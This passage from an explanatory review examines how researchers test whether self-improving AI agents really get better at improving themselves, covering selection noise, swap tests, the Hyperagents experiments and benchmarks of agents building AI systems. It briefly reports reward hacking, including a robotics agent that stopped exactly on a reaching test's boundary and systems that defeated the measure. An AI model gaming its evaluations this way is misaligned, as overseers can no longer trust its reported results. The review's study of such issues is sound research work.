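Chance alone can produce a gain. In the earlier example, the original agent resolved 30 of 100 unseen bugs and the agent with the search tool resolved 36. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 6.6 points, which is larger than the six-point gain. With about 490 bugs, a six-point gain would be twice its standard error. Giving both agents the same bugs and comparing them bug by bug usually reduces the number needed.

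**Selection noise** arises when researchers test many candidates and report the best. Suppose a system produces 80 agents, none any better than the original, and each has a 20% chance of solving any given task. On a test of 50 tasks, each agent will solve ten on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2.8 tasks. The probability that any one agent solves 17 or more is only 1.4%, but the probability that at least one of the 80 does so is

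1 − (1 − 0.0144)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.69

Let F(k) be the probability that one agent solves at most k tasks. The probability that the best of the 80 solves more than k is then 1 − F(k)⁸⁰. Adding these probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an expected score for the best agent of 17.3 tasks, or 34.6%. The search appears to have raised performance by nearly 15 points, although it has produced no real improvement. The winner's expected score on 50 fresh tasks is still 20%.

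More tasks reduce the error but don't remove it. With 200 tasks per agent, the expected best score would still be about 27%. The 80 agents in a real run differ in quality and are related to each other, so the calculation shows how large the effect can be but doesn't estimate its size in any particular experiment.

The Polyglot results follow this pattern. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both, at 14.0% and 14.2%, which suggests that the 50 tasks weren't easier. The gain shrank by nearly a third, from 24 points to 16.5, probably because of both selection noise and tuning to the 50 tasks. Repeating the search doesn't correct for this, because every run selects its winner in the same way.

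A statistical rule can limit how many useless changes get through. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents SEA, a system that accepts a self-modification only if it passes a test that draws on a fixed error budget. "Anytime-valid" tests keep their stated error rate even if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. The budget matters because errors accumulate. If a system tries 80 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will accept four on average. To keep the chance of even one mistake below 5%, it could allow each change an error rate of 0.05/80, or about 0.06%. The validation margin in the Two-Gate rule has a similar purpose. Strict rules like these also reject many small improvements, and they would reject the temporary setbacks that the Darwin Gödel Machine later built on.

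**Tuning to the test**, or overfitting, was possible in the SWE-bench run because the model that suggested changes could see the official tests, although the agent itself could not. All 200 tasks also came from three open-source projects, and about three-quarters came from one, the web framework Django. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had stored answers to particular tests.

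Moving agents between benchmarks gave mixed results. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. Results were also mixed when the language model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original 19.0%, but the Polyglot agent led the original by only 1.2 points on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues take the results on both benchmarks as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The evidence is strong for the SWE-bench agent, but the Polyglot agent's 1.2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

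**Extra computation** can raise an agent's score even if its method of solving problems is no better. If an agent solves 30% of tasks on each attempt and can recognise a correct answer, three independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. The best SWE-bench agent's changes included a rule to make up to three attempts if it had produced no usable code. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the original, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

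**Learning the answer format** can produce a large gain at once. If an agent solves 40 of 100 problems but writes 15 of those answers in a form the scoring program can't read, it scores 25%. One line of instructions could raise its score to 40%. Some of the early gain in paper review in the Hyperagents experiments came from learning the format. This fix is useful, but to find out how much else improved, researchers must give the original agent the same instruction.

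Systems have also sometimes raised their scores by defeating the measure instead of doing the task better.

### Whether gains carry over to new tasks

A held-out test usually contains new tasks of the same kind, so it may not reveal that an improvement helps only with that kind of task. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that moves step by step away from the tasks on which an agent improved itself. Its six games form three pairs, each depending mainly on one skill. A farm-planning game and a card-battle game test planning. A version of Minesweeper and a text adventure with hidden rules test reasoning. Collecting resources in Minecraft and finding a way through a maze test exploration.

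Xu and colleagues tested three systems, all with frozen language models. ACE adds to a written playbook of advice. AHE changes prompts, tools and the rest of the scaffold. HyperAgents can edit the agent's whole codebase. Each system worked through a series of tasks from one game and revised itself after each task. The table shows the number of cases in which the revised agent scored higher than the earlier one. Except at the last level, there is one case for each combination of system and game.

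| Level | Test tasks | Score rose |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A task the agent met before, compared with its first attempt | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New tasks from the same game at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game that depends on the same skill | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that depends on a different skill (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

Most gains carried over to new tasks from the same game, but only half carried over to the partner game. G0 is an exception partly because its baseline is often an agent that has already revised itself several times, so there is less left to gain. G0 still shows that an agent can get worse at tasks it has already met while getting better at new ones, as ACE did on Minesweeper and AHE did on Minecraft.

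Similarity between two games poorly predicted whether practice on one would help with the other. Practice on the text adventure raised all three systems' scores on Minesweeper, but practice on Minesweeper slightly lowered all three systems' scores on the text adventure. HyperAgents did marginally better at farming after practising the card game (1.191) than after practising farming (1.179). It also scored higher on new card battles after practising on varied ones (1.433) than after practising on the same one repeatedly (0.772).

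These scores are relative to solutions that a search program finds, which aren't always the best possible, so they can exceed 1. To compare games, Xu and colleagues convert each gain into a headroom-closed index:

HCI = (new score − old score) / (reference score − old score)

An agent that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 with a reference score of 1 has closed half of its headroom. HyperAgents closed 100% of its headroom on new card battles, but this doesn't mean it played perfectly, because the published percentages fit a reference equal to its own final score. The index (HCI) also becomes unstable when the old score is close to the reference. On repeated Minecraft tasks, for example, AHE fell from 0.903 to 0.728 and received an HCI of −179%.

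Xu and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars, and the Minecraft and maze tests at G1 and above have only five tasks each. Small changes in either direction, such as the losses on the text adventure, may therefore be noise. The finding that new tasks from a familiar game are a much easier test than a new game is more secure because it rests on more comparisons.

Most of the changes were specific to a single game. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the 915 proposals that survived in the final agents, and people reviewed a sample of 100. About 88% of the proposals changed prompts or memory, and 12% changed the scaffold. None changed the improver, although HyperAgents had permission to do so. In a separate trial on the card game, a variant with explicit permission to revise its improver did so and scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed. A single comparison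 on one game is only weak evidence that the revised improver was better.

### What a sound test of gain must control

- **Selection:** the final score comes from held-out tasks.
- **Chance:** researchers repeat the whole search as well as the final test, and report the spread for the controls too.
- **Running costs:** the original and changed agents use the same model, with equal limits on time, attempts and computation.
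- **Search costs:** each control search gets the same total budget as the full system.
- **Format:** the original agent receives the same instructions about how to present its answers.
- **Range:** the tests include harder tasks and tasks of a different kind.
- **The measure:** people check that the tests accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and the system can't alter them.

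## Getting better at self-improvement

A system can pass all of these checks without getting any better at improving itself. Suppose a coding agent resolves 30 of 100 held-out bugs, then 36 after one self-edit, 41 after two and 45 after three. It may have made every edit the same way, by reading the log of its latest failed task and writing a tool that would have helped. The score would then rise because the tools accumulate, even though the agent is no better at choosing which tools to write. Recursive self-improvement requires earlier edits to make later ones better or faster, so testing for it requires measuring how well the agent improves itself.

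### What a rising score leaves open

The trend in gains from round to round doesn't settle whether a system is getting better at improving itself. If the system fixes six bugs, then five, then four, it may be running out of ideas, or the remaining bugs may be harder. Gains can also grow when the system's skill at making improvements hasn't changed, because after several rounds of small repairs it may arrive at a design in which its usual kind of tool works unusually well.

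Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove that more runs of the same kind may not help. They write g(s, I) for the expected gain when improver I works on design s with a fixed budget. A later improver I′ is better than an earlier one I at design s if

g(s, I′) > g(s, I)

An ordinary run never shows both sides of this inequality, because the design and the improver change together. If the coding agent's fourth edit brings three more bugs, its record looks like this:

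| | Improver from round 0 | Improver from round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Design from round 0 | 6 bugs gained | Not observed |
| Design from round 3 | Not observed | 3 bugs gained |

If the round-3 improver would have gained nine bugs on the original design, it has become more productive and the work has become harder. If it would have gained six, it is no better on that design. The proof covers systems in which each design always comes with one particular improver. For such a system, a model in which the improver makes no difference fits the record as well as any other. Filling the empty cells requires what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, in which the earlier and later improvers each work on identical copies of one design with the same budget.

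The improvement curve of ECG-RSI, a system that improves a model for reading heart traces, has several possible explanations. Over three rounds, the model's error rate on the cases that guided the search fell from 39.63% to 21.33%, but its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. The improver may have got worse, the model may have neared the best performance it could reach, or the later rounds may have fitted the guiding cases too closely.

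The number of accepted edits is no better a guide. Imagine a loop that keeps a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current design, and suppose that no proposal is really any better. If the errors in the scores are independent, the i-th design tested has a 1/i chance of setting a new record. With 99 proposals, the loop should therefore accept

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

edits, and with 1,000 proposals it should accept about 6.5. Real edits are related to each other, so this is a reference point and not a forecast. A robotics loop that the same audit describes accepted skill changes only after replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. It ran for 123 rounds, and the robot never once succeeded at the target task. The test for reaching an object counted any position within a sphere, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

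### Scoring an improver by the programs it improves

STOP, whose only editable part is its improver, needs a number for how good that improver is. Eric Zelikman and colleagues, who built the system, call this number the meta-utility. An improver I takes a program s, a function u that scores programs, and a language model L, and returns a revised program. Its meta-utility is the average score of the programs it returns over a set D of tasks:

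û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ E[u(I(u, s, L))], summed over every task (u, s) in D

The E averages over the randomness in the model's answers. Suppose the original improver receives three programs and returns versions that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so its meta-utility is 0.6. A revised improver receives the same programs and returns versions that score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, so its meta-utility is 0.7. Because both improvers received the same programs, the difference of 0.1 comes from the improver, apart from chance.

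STOP then uses this number to improve the improver:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The improver revises its own code the same way it revises any other program, with the meta-utility as the scoring function. The seed improver prompts the language model for several revisions and keeps the one with the highest score. Later versions can use a different strategy.

Zelikman and colleagues evolved an improver on one problem, recovering a hidden rule from noisy data. When they tested it on five other problems, it did better than the seed on all of them. However, Chen and colleagues report that self-improvement produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The code for recursion was the same in each case, so letting a model rewrite the improver helps little if the model can't write a better one.

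The meta-utility measures an improver directly, but it takes a lot of computation, since scoring a single version means running it on every task in D. It also records final scores rather than gains, so two improvers are comparable only if they start from the same programs. Meta-utilities from different sets of tasks are not comparable either.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

When the program that solves tasks also edits itself, the search produces evidence about which agents have better descendants. Wenyi Wang and colleagues used this evidence in the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), a coding system similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name refers partly to the biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

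Their measure, clade metaproductivity (CMP), is the score that an agent's lineage can be expected to reach by the time the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over every a′ in the final clade of a

U(a′) is the score of agent a′, and the expectation covers the different ways the rest of the search might go. The clade includes a itself. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. Nobody can know it in advance, so they estimate it from the tests already run on the agent and its descendants:

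estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

The definition uses the best descendant, while the estimate pools all of them. Pooling makes the estimate less sensitive to one lucky score and gives more weight to the agents with the most test results.

An agent can score better than another but have worse-performing descendants. In an invented example, each parent agent has three children, and every parent and child attempts 60 tasks.

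| | Tasks solved by the agent | Tasks solved by its children | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 (50%) | 18, 15, 15 | 78 of 240 (32.5%) |
| Agent B | 24 (40%) | 30, 33, 33 | 120 of 240 (50%) |

Agent A may have tools that work well on the tasks but make its code hard to edit, so its changes usually break something. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, A has a weight of 0.5/4 = 0.125 and B has a weight of 0.27/4 = 0.067, so the system is nearly twice as likely to choose A as a parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution that follows the clade's record and narrows as test results accumulate, then expands the agent with the highest number. Agents with few results have wider distributions, so they are still expanded occasionally.

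Wang and colleagues found that benchmark scores and the success of descendants diverge in practice. They also report that their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found better coding agents than earlier methods on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, with less computing time. It is less clear how far this advantage extends to other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro when the developers of a rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, used it as a baseline. Because a competitor ran that experiment, the result needs independent repetition.

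Clade metaproductivity is well suited to deciding which agent to expand, but it doesn't isolate an agent's skill at making improvements. Descendants inherit most of their parent's code, so B's children may do well because B's code is a good foundation, and they might have done just as well if A had edited that code. A lineage's prospects also depend on how much of the search remains, because an agent that appears in the last round has no time to produce descendants.

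### Holding the improver fixed

Zhang and colleagues define a measure in *Hyperagents* that comes closer to isolating the improver. Improvement@k, or imp@k, gives an improver M a starting agent A and k attempts to produce better ones. M can build on its own earlier attempts, but it can't change itself. The measure is the difference between the best agent it produces and the agent it started from:

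imp@k = max U(A′) − U(A), over the k agents A′ that M produces

If A scores 0.20 and the best of 50 successors scores 0.45, then imp@50 is 0.25. Using the same scores to choose the best successor and to report the result would bring back selection noise. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by choosing the successor on validation tasks and reporting its score on separate test tasks.

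Comparing two improvers' imp@k from the same starting agent is a swap test. Imp@k has two weaknesses. A rise from 0.0 to 0.1 counts the same as a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, although the second is usually harder. It also counts attempts rather than computation, so an improver that makes more model calls per attempt has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and leave comparisons at equal computation to future work.

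### The Hyperagents experiments

Before measuring improvers directly, Zhang and colleagues tested whether DGM-Hyperagents, a method whose improver can rewrite itself, produces better task agents. They ran each method five times and reported medians with 95% confidence intervals.

Coding was the least favourable comparison for DGM-Hyperagents, because the Darwin Gödel Machine already has an improvement procedure that people designed for coding. After 80 rounds, DGM-Hyperagents had raised its score on the 50 Polyglot tasks from 14.0% to 34.0% (interval 30.0–38.0), and on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1–28.0). The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 38.0% and 30.7%, respectively. The editable improver therefore brought no visible advantage in coding, although it nearly matched the human-designed procedure.

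The more informative experiments combined two other tasks in a single run of 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula a learning program uses to score how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. The robot had to walk forward during the search but raise its body as high as possible in the final test, so a reward function copied from the walking task would fail. The table gives median test scores, with confidence intervals in brackets.

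| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| The initial improver makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
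| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

DGM-Hyperagents had the highest median in both columns. In robotics, the existing design rewards height, which teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can. DGM-Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught it to jump, while the hand-customised system's rewards often taught it only to stand. The hand-customised system had the higher-scoring rival's archive and a plan-writing prompt that people had adapted to the new tasks. The difference between its median and that of DGM-Hyperagents is not statistically significant in either column. The evidence supports the claim that a system can replace human customisation of its improvement procedure, but not the claim that it does this better than people.

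The zeros in the paper-review column exaggerate the differences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement was just learning the answer format. A version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent can get about half of the available score without judging the papers, as long as its answers are readable. The scoring rules also increased the penalty for early failures, because an agent that failed a preliminary test in either kind of work got zero for the remaining training tasks in both.

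Freezing the improver lowered both medians, and Zhang and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. But each method had only five runs, and the smallest exact two-sided p-value that their Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for five pairs is 0.0625. A value below 0.05 requires either a one-sided test or an approximation that is rough for so few runs, so the size of the gap is more persuasive than the p-value.

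Even if the difference were reliable, its cause would be unclear, because the two versions worked on different designs after the first few rounds. The comparison shows the value of letting the improver change over a whole run, but it doesn't show that the final improver would beat the first one if both started from the same design.

### Moving an improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by giving improvers from the paper-review and robotics runs the unfamiliar task of marking solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent had to predict which of four marks a human expert had given.

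They chose one agent from each of the five runs based on how much its descendants improved on it. For each agent with at least three descendants, they averaged the descendants' gains over that agent, multiplying each gain by 0.6 for every generation separating the two. A child that scored 0.10 higher contributed 0.06 to the average, and a great-grandchild with the same gain contributed about 0.02. This discount favours agents that produce better successors within a few generations. The measure resembles clade metaproductivity, but it counts only gains over the agent, so an agent doesn't rank higher just because its descendants inherit its high score.

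Each improver then had 50 attempts, during which it couldn't change itself. To find the source of the benefit, Zhang and colleagues also separated the improver from the task agent by removing the code changes belonging to one or the other.

| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
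| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each median's confidence interval runs from the worst of its five runs to the best, so the individual scores are more informative. All ten runs with an evolved improver gained between 0.54 and 0.66. Nine of the ten runs with the original improver gained 0.19 or less, and the tenth, which started from a transferred task agent, gained 0.56. Improvers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 (interval 0.0–0.010).

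The comparison that transfers only the improver is the strongest evidence in *Hyperagents*, because both improvers start from the same task agent and get the same number of attempts. Chen and colleagues had objected that the transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the improver. The version dated 3 November 2026, after their mid-October cut-off, includes this comparison, which answers their objection.

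Some evolved improvers retained useful habits. One kept notes on what earlier versions had done and why. In paper review, it recorded that generation 55 was 63% accurate but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced at 61%, and that generation 66 had over-corrected, accepting 94% of papers, and was 52% accurate. Its next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. Comparing versions lets an improver detect when a change has made things worse, which the original improver's one-line instruction did not require.

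However, the starting point limits what the result means. The mathematics grader also began at 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, while an existing human-designed grader scores 0.67 on the same test. The evolved improvers could turn a grader that didn't work into one that worked nearly as well as the human design, and the original improver mostly couldn't. This doesn't establish whether they are better at improving a grader that already works. In one further run, a transferred improver started from the human-designed grader and raised its score from 0.67 to 0.70 after 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. We can't credit the evolved improver with that gain without knowing how much the original improver would improve the same grader.

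To test whether the benefit lasts, Zhang and colleagues let the improvers change again and ran the system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds. It reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) when it started from the transferred agents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) when it started from the initial agent, but the difference was not significant. They see this as support for the possibility that improvements compound across runs. The results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, in which earlier experience gave the system a head start and the run without it largely caught up. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and they state that the results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

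The same pattern appeared when agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started from random choice, and in every run they reinvented a standard method for balancing promising options against untried ones. The average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. None of these differences was significant, but they give no sign that the agents' rules were better than the human-written one.

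### How often studies test the recursive claim

To find out how common such tests are, Chen and colleagues searched a public archive for papers up to 17 October 2026 that use "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, more than half of which had appeared since the start of September. Among the 173 papers, 114 presented and evaluated a working improvement loop, and 90 called their own system recursively self-improving.

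The audit recorded 30 items for each of the 114 papers, such as what the system changed, which tasks the researchers tested it on and how many times they ran the loop. A language-model assistant proposed the first set of codes, with references to the text. A human coder then independently coded a random sample of 30 papers. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174 of them. The assistant was therefore much less reliable than the human, and it tended to give papers too much credit for clean testing. Outside this sample, no person checked most of the codes individually. However, a separate human coder examined every paper that claimed to have produced a better improver, so the figures on that point are more reliable.

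Of the 90 papers, 60% reported tests on tasks that weren't used in selection (45% in the human-coded sample). Only 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs (14% in the human-coded sample), and most reported a single run or didn't state the number. A single search can succeed by luck, however carefully researchers test its final agent.

Twenty-six papers claimed that their improvement procedure itself had become better. They supported the claim with different kinds of comparison:

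| Comparison | Papers |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, identical start, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, identical start, no matched budget stated | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one over a whole run | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as a changing against a frozen evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Only the four papers in the top row ran the swap test in full. One is STOP, which had mixed results across language models. In another, MetaRSI, an updated improver raised one copy of a system by 7.2 points, while the original improver raised an identical copy by 4.9. This meets the audit's strict definition of an improver gain, but only for one update from one starting system. AIDE², which is not among the 26, compared an agent it had discovered with a human-engineered one, running each as an improver three times from the same start. The two ended at 0.780 and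 0.782, and its developers called the result inconclusive.

An untested improver may still have improved, and some researchers may have run comparisons that they didn't publish. The search also leaves out similar systems that don't use the phrase, so Chen and colleagues applied the same standard to 20 well-known works on self-improvement, most of them outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had compared improvers from identical starting points with a matched budget.

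### An experiment that would detect compounding

Even a successful swap test compares only two improvers. Compounding means that the improver's own gains grow from one round to the next, so testing for it requires several improvers from the same run.

Researchers could save a system's improver at rounds 0, 10, 20 and 30, and choose a set of starting agents that none of these improvers had worked on. Each starting agent should already answer in the right format, so that an easy repair doesn't determine the result, and should have plenty of room to improve. Every saved improver would work on a fresh copy of every starting agent, with the same compute budget and without changing itself. Its productivity would be the average gain on held-out tasks. Three invented sets of results, in percentage points, illustrate how to read the outcome.

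| Improver from round | One-off gain | Steady gains | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

All three improvers end up more productive than they began, so a swap test between the first and last versions would be positive for each. In the first column, the system found only one good habit, such as keeping notes. In the second, productivity rises by the same amount every ten rounds. The increase grows only in the third column, from one point to two to four. If all four numbers in a column were equal, any rise in the system's ordinary score would have come from a fixed level of skill.

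The third column would still not show why productivity grew. The original improver, applied repeatedly to its own code, might have produced the same series by accumulating good edits, just as the coding agent accumulated tools. Another swap can resolve this. Researchers would give the improvers from rounds 0 and 30 identical copies of an improver program to revise on equal budgets, then measure the productivity of the two revised programs. If the round-30 improver's version is reliably more productive, skill at improving agents has carried over into skill at making improvers, which is the feedback that recursion requires.

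Two papers in the audit come close to the first half of this design. One applied improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial agent, and the other applied the outputs of three successive iterations to the same seed model. Both report that the later versions did better, but neither states that the budgets matched. A full version of the design would also have to repeat the original run several times, since a single run yields only one sequence of improvers.

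The experiment would take substantial but not prohibitive computation. Running four improvers on five starting agents, with five repeats of 50 attempts each, makes 5,000 attempts. Zhang and colleagues used about 33 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, for every 100 rounds of self-modification. At that rate, the attempts would take about 1.65 billion tokens for each original run, not counting the computation needed to test the agents they produce.

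## Testing whether AI agents can build AI systems

In the experiments so far, systems edited their own code. Researchers have also tested a related ability, **design skill**, which is how well an agent can build parts of an AI system under test conditions. The agent receives some starting code, a budget and a score to raise. It builds a separate system, such as another agent, a small language model, or the software that runs a large one. The agent's own weights and scaffold don't change, so even an excellent result isn't self-modification.

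Researchers use an agent's skill at designing other AI systems as a proxy for self-redesign because outsiders can't test self-redesign on the parts that matter most. An agent that runs on a commercial model can't reach the model's weights or training code, and a full training run costs too much to repeat for every test. A separate system can be small, all agents can start from the same one, and researchers can compare the result with software that people built for the same job. The work is also similar, so an agent that can't improve the training code of a model with a billion parameters is unlikely to improve the code that produces its own successor. Concluding that an agent could build its successor because it succeeded on small parts takes several more assumptions.

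### Programming other agents

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (June 2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues had coding agents write other agents for five domains: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, competitive programming, repairs to real software, and long command-line tasks. The coding agent worked alone for 12 hours in the first three domains and 24 hours in the other two. It could submit the agent it was writing for scoring on a set of development tasks as often as it liked, but the final score came from a hidden test set.

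The builder can't choose the model inside its program. In mathematics, science and competitive programming the program must use Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and in the other two domains it must use Claude Haiku 4.5. The builder therefore only designs a scaffold and decides how the program uses its time.

Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of builder and domain, running each three times. Only five averaged above the human baseline. The table gives the best average in each domain, as the share of tasks solved.

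| Domain | Human baseline | Best agent-built program | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.733 | 0.783 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Science | 0.597 | 0.572 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Competitive programming | 0.555 | 0.557 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Software repair | 0.637 | 0.609 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Command line | 0.326 | 0.393 | Claude Opus 4.7 |

Two of the five leads are negligible. Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead by 0.002 in competitive programming and by 0.011 in mathematics, where the lead amounts to less than one problem on a test of 60. The human baselines also differ in strength. For software repair and the command line, the baseline is Terminus-2, the stronger of two scaffolds that people had engineered for such work. Lu and colleagues name no comparable scaffold for the other three domains, so the baseline there appears to be their minimal agent, which gives the model standard prompts.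 If so, the builders that fell short in science failed to improve on standard prompts.

The builders were also inconsistent. The standard deviation across runs was above 0.1 in a third of the combinations, while no human baseline had a standard deviation above 0.053. Claude Sonnet 4.6's three science programs scored 0.565, 0.585 and zero. Some zeros in the study came from programs that held all their answers until the end and lost them when time ran out.

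The best programs were simple. In mathematics, science and competitive programming, they sampled many answers in parallel and took a majority vote, and some ran code to help with the reasoning. The instructions for the mathematics task had already suggested both voting over several solutions and turning problems into code, so a high score on that task is evidence that the builder can implement and tune a known method, but not that it can find one. In software repair, the best program took precautions similar to those of experienced programmers: it searched the code for names in the bug report before first calling the model, blocked edits to test files, and checked its changes for syntax errors before finishing.

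### Rewriting a training algorithm

A scaffold is the easiest part of a system to redesign. *AI4AI-Bench*, from August 2026, instead tests agents on rewriting the training algorithm. Each of its ten tasks starts from a working research codebase with a different kind of training method, such as fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards successful behaviour), or pruning (which shrinks a network by removing weights). The agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300, an AI processor, to rewrite the algorithm, and can check its ideas with a quick approximate test.

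When the four hours end, the researchers keep only the agent's code, not any weights it trained. They run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator hidden from the agent then scores the resulting model. The baseline is the original algorithm, put through the same procedure with the same hardware and time limit.

Because the ten tasks have different measures, the researchers convert every result to one scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. For a result better than the original's,

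score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (distance closed ÷ distance from the original result to the optimum)

The pruning task is scored on perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The scale uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is the model's average prediction error. The original algorithm leaves the pruned model with a perplexity of 53.4 (logarithm 3.98), and one submission reduced this to 16.2 (logarithm 2.79). The optimum is a perplexity of 1 (logarithm 0), so the submission closed (3.98 − 2.79)/3.98 = 0.30 of the distance to the optimum and scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

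A model could reach that optimum only by predicting every word of the test text with certainty, which no model can do, so low scores are partly a product of the scale. The mean score was 0.166 over 290 attempts, from 29 combinations of model and reasoning effort, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the algorithm the agent started with, including those that produced no usable model. This count is more informative than the scores because it doesn't depend on the optimum.

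To apply the benchmark's distinction between execution and learning, the researchers had a language model read the code changes in each submission and match them to eight categories.

| How the run is executed | How the model learns |
|---|---|
| How long training lasts and how often it saves | The loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces |
| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | The supervision, if the agent adds a new training signal |
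| Which saved copy of the model to keep | The update rule |
| How much trainable capacity to add, and where | The training data |

Most submissions fell into more than one category, so a submission counted as changing how the model learns if it made any change listed in the right-hand column. Of the 263 submissions whose changes the language model could classify, 141 changed only the execution and 122 changed how the model learns.

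The boundary is debatable. Extra trainable capacity counts as execution here, but it lets a model express more functions, so it would be a representational change on Wang and colleagues' five axes. New training data counts as a change in learning even if the update rule stays the same, but only 21 submissions changed the data, so moving them to the other side would change the split little.

Submissions that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126. One task accounts for part of the gap. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the original reinforcement-learning algorithm produced a model that solved 17% of the boards. Some agents instead generated boards, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. Their models solved every board. Without this task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems also made such changes more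 often, so some of the remaining gap may come from their general ability rather than the type of change.

Raising agents' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed the learning from 8% to 64%, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196. An agent's used depth in such a task therefore depends heavily on a setting that the tester can choose.

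Some gains came from extra computation. The original pruning algorithm removes weights once and does no training. One of the best submissions added two rounds of training afterward and brought perplexity down to about 13. The original had the same time available but wasn't written to use it. The submission is a better way to produce a small model within 12 hours, but it doesn't show that the agent found a better rule for choosing which weights to remove.

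### Building six parts of an AI system

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) tests a much wider range of work. Agents start from minimal code, without internet access, and build part of an AI system at each of six stages. The human baselines are existing software or published recipes, run on the same hardware. The table compares these baselines with the results of the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code scaffold.

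| Task | Budget | Human baseline | Baseline score | Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
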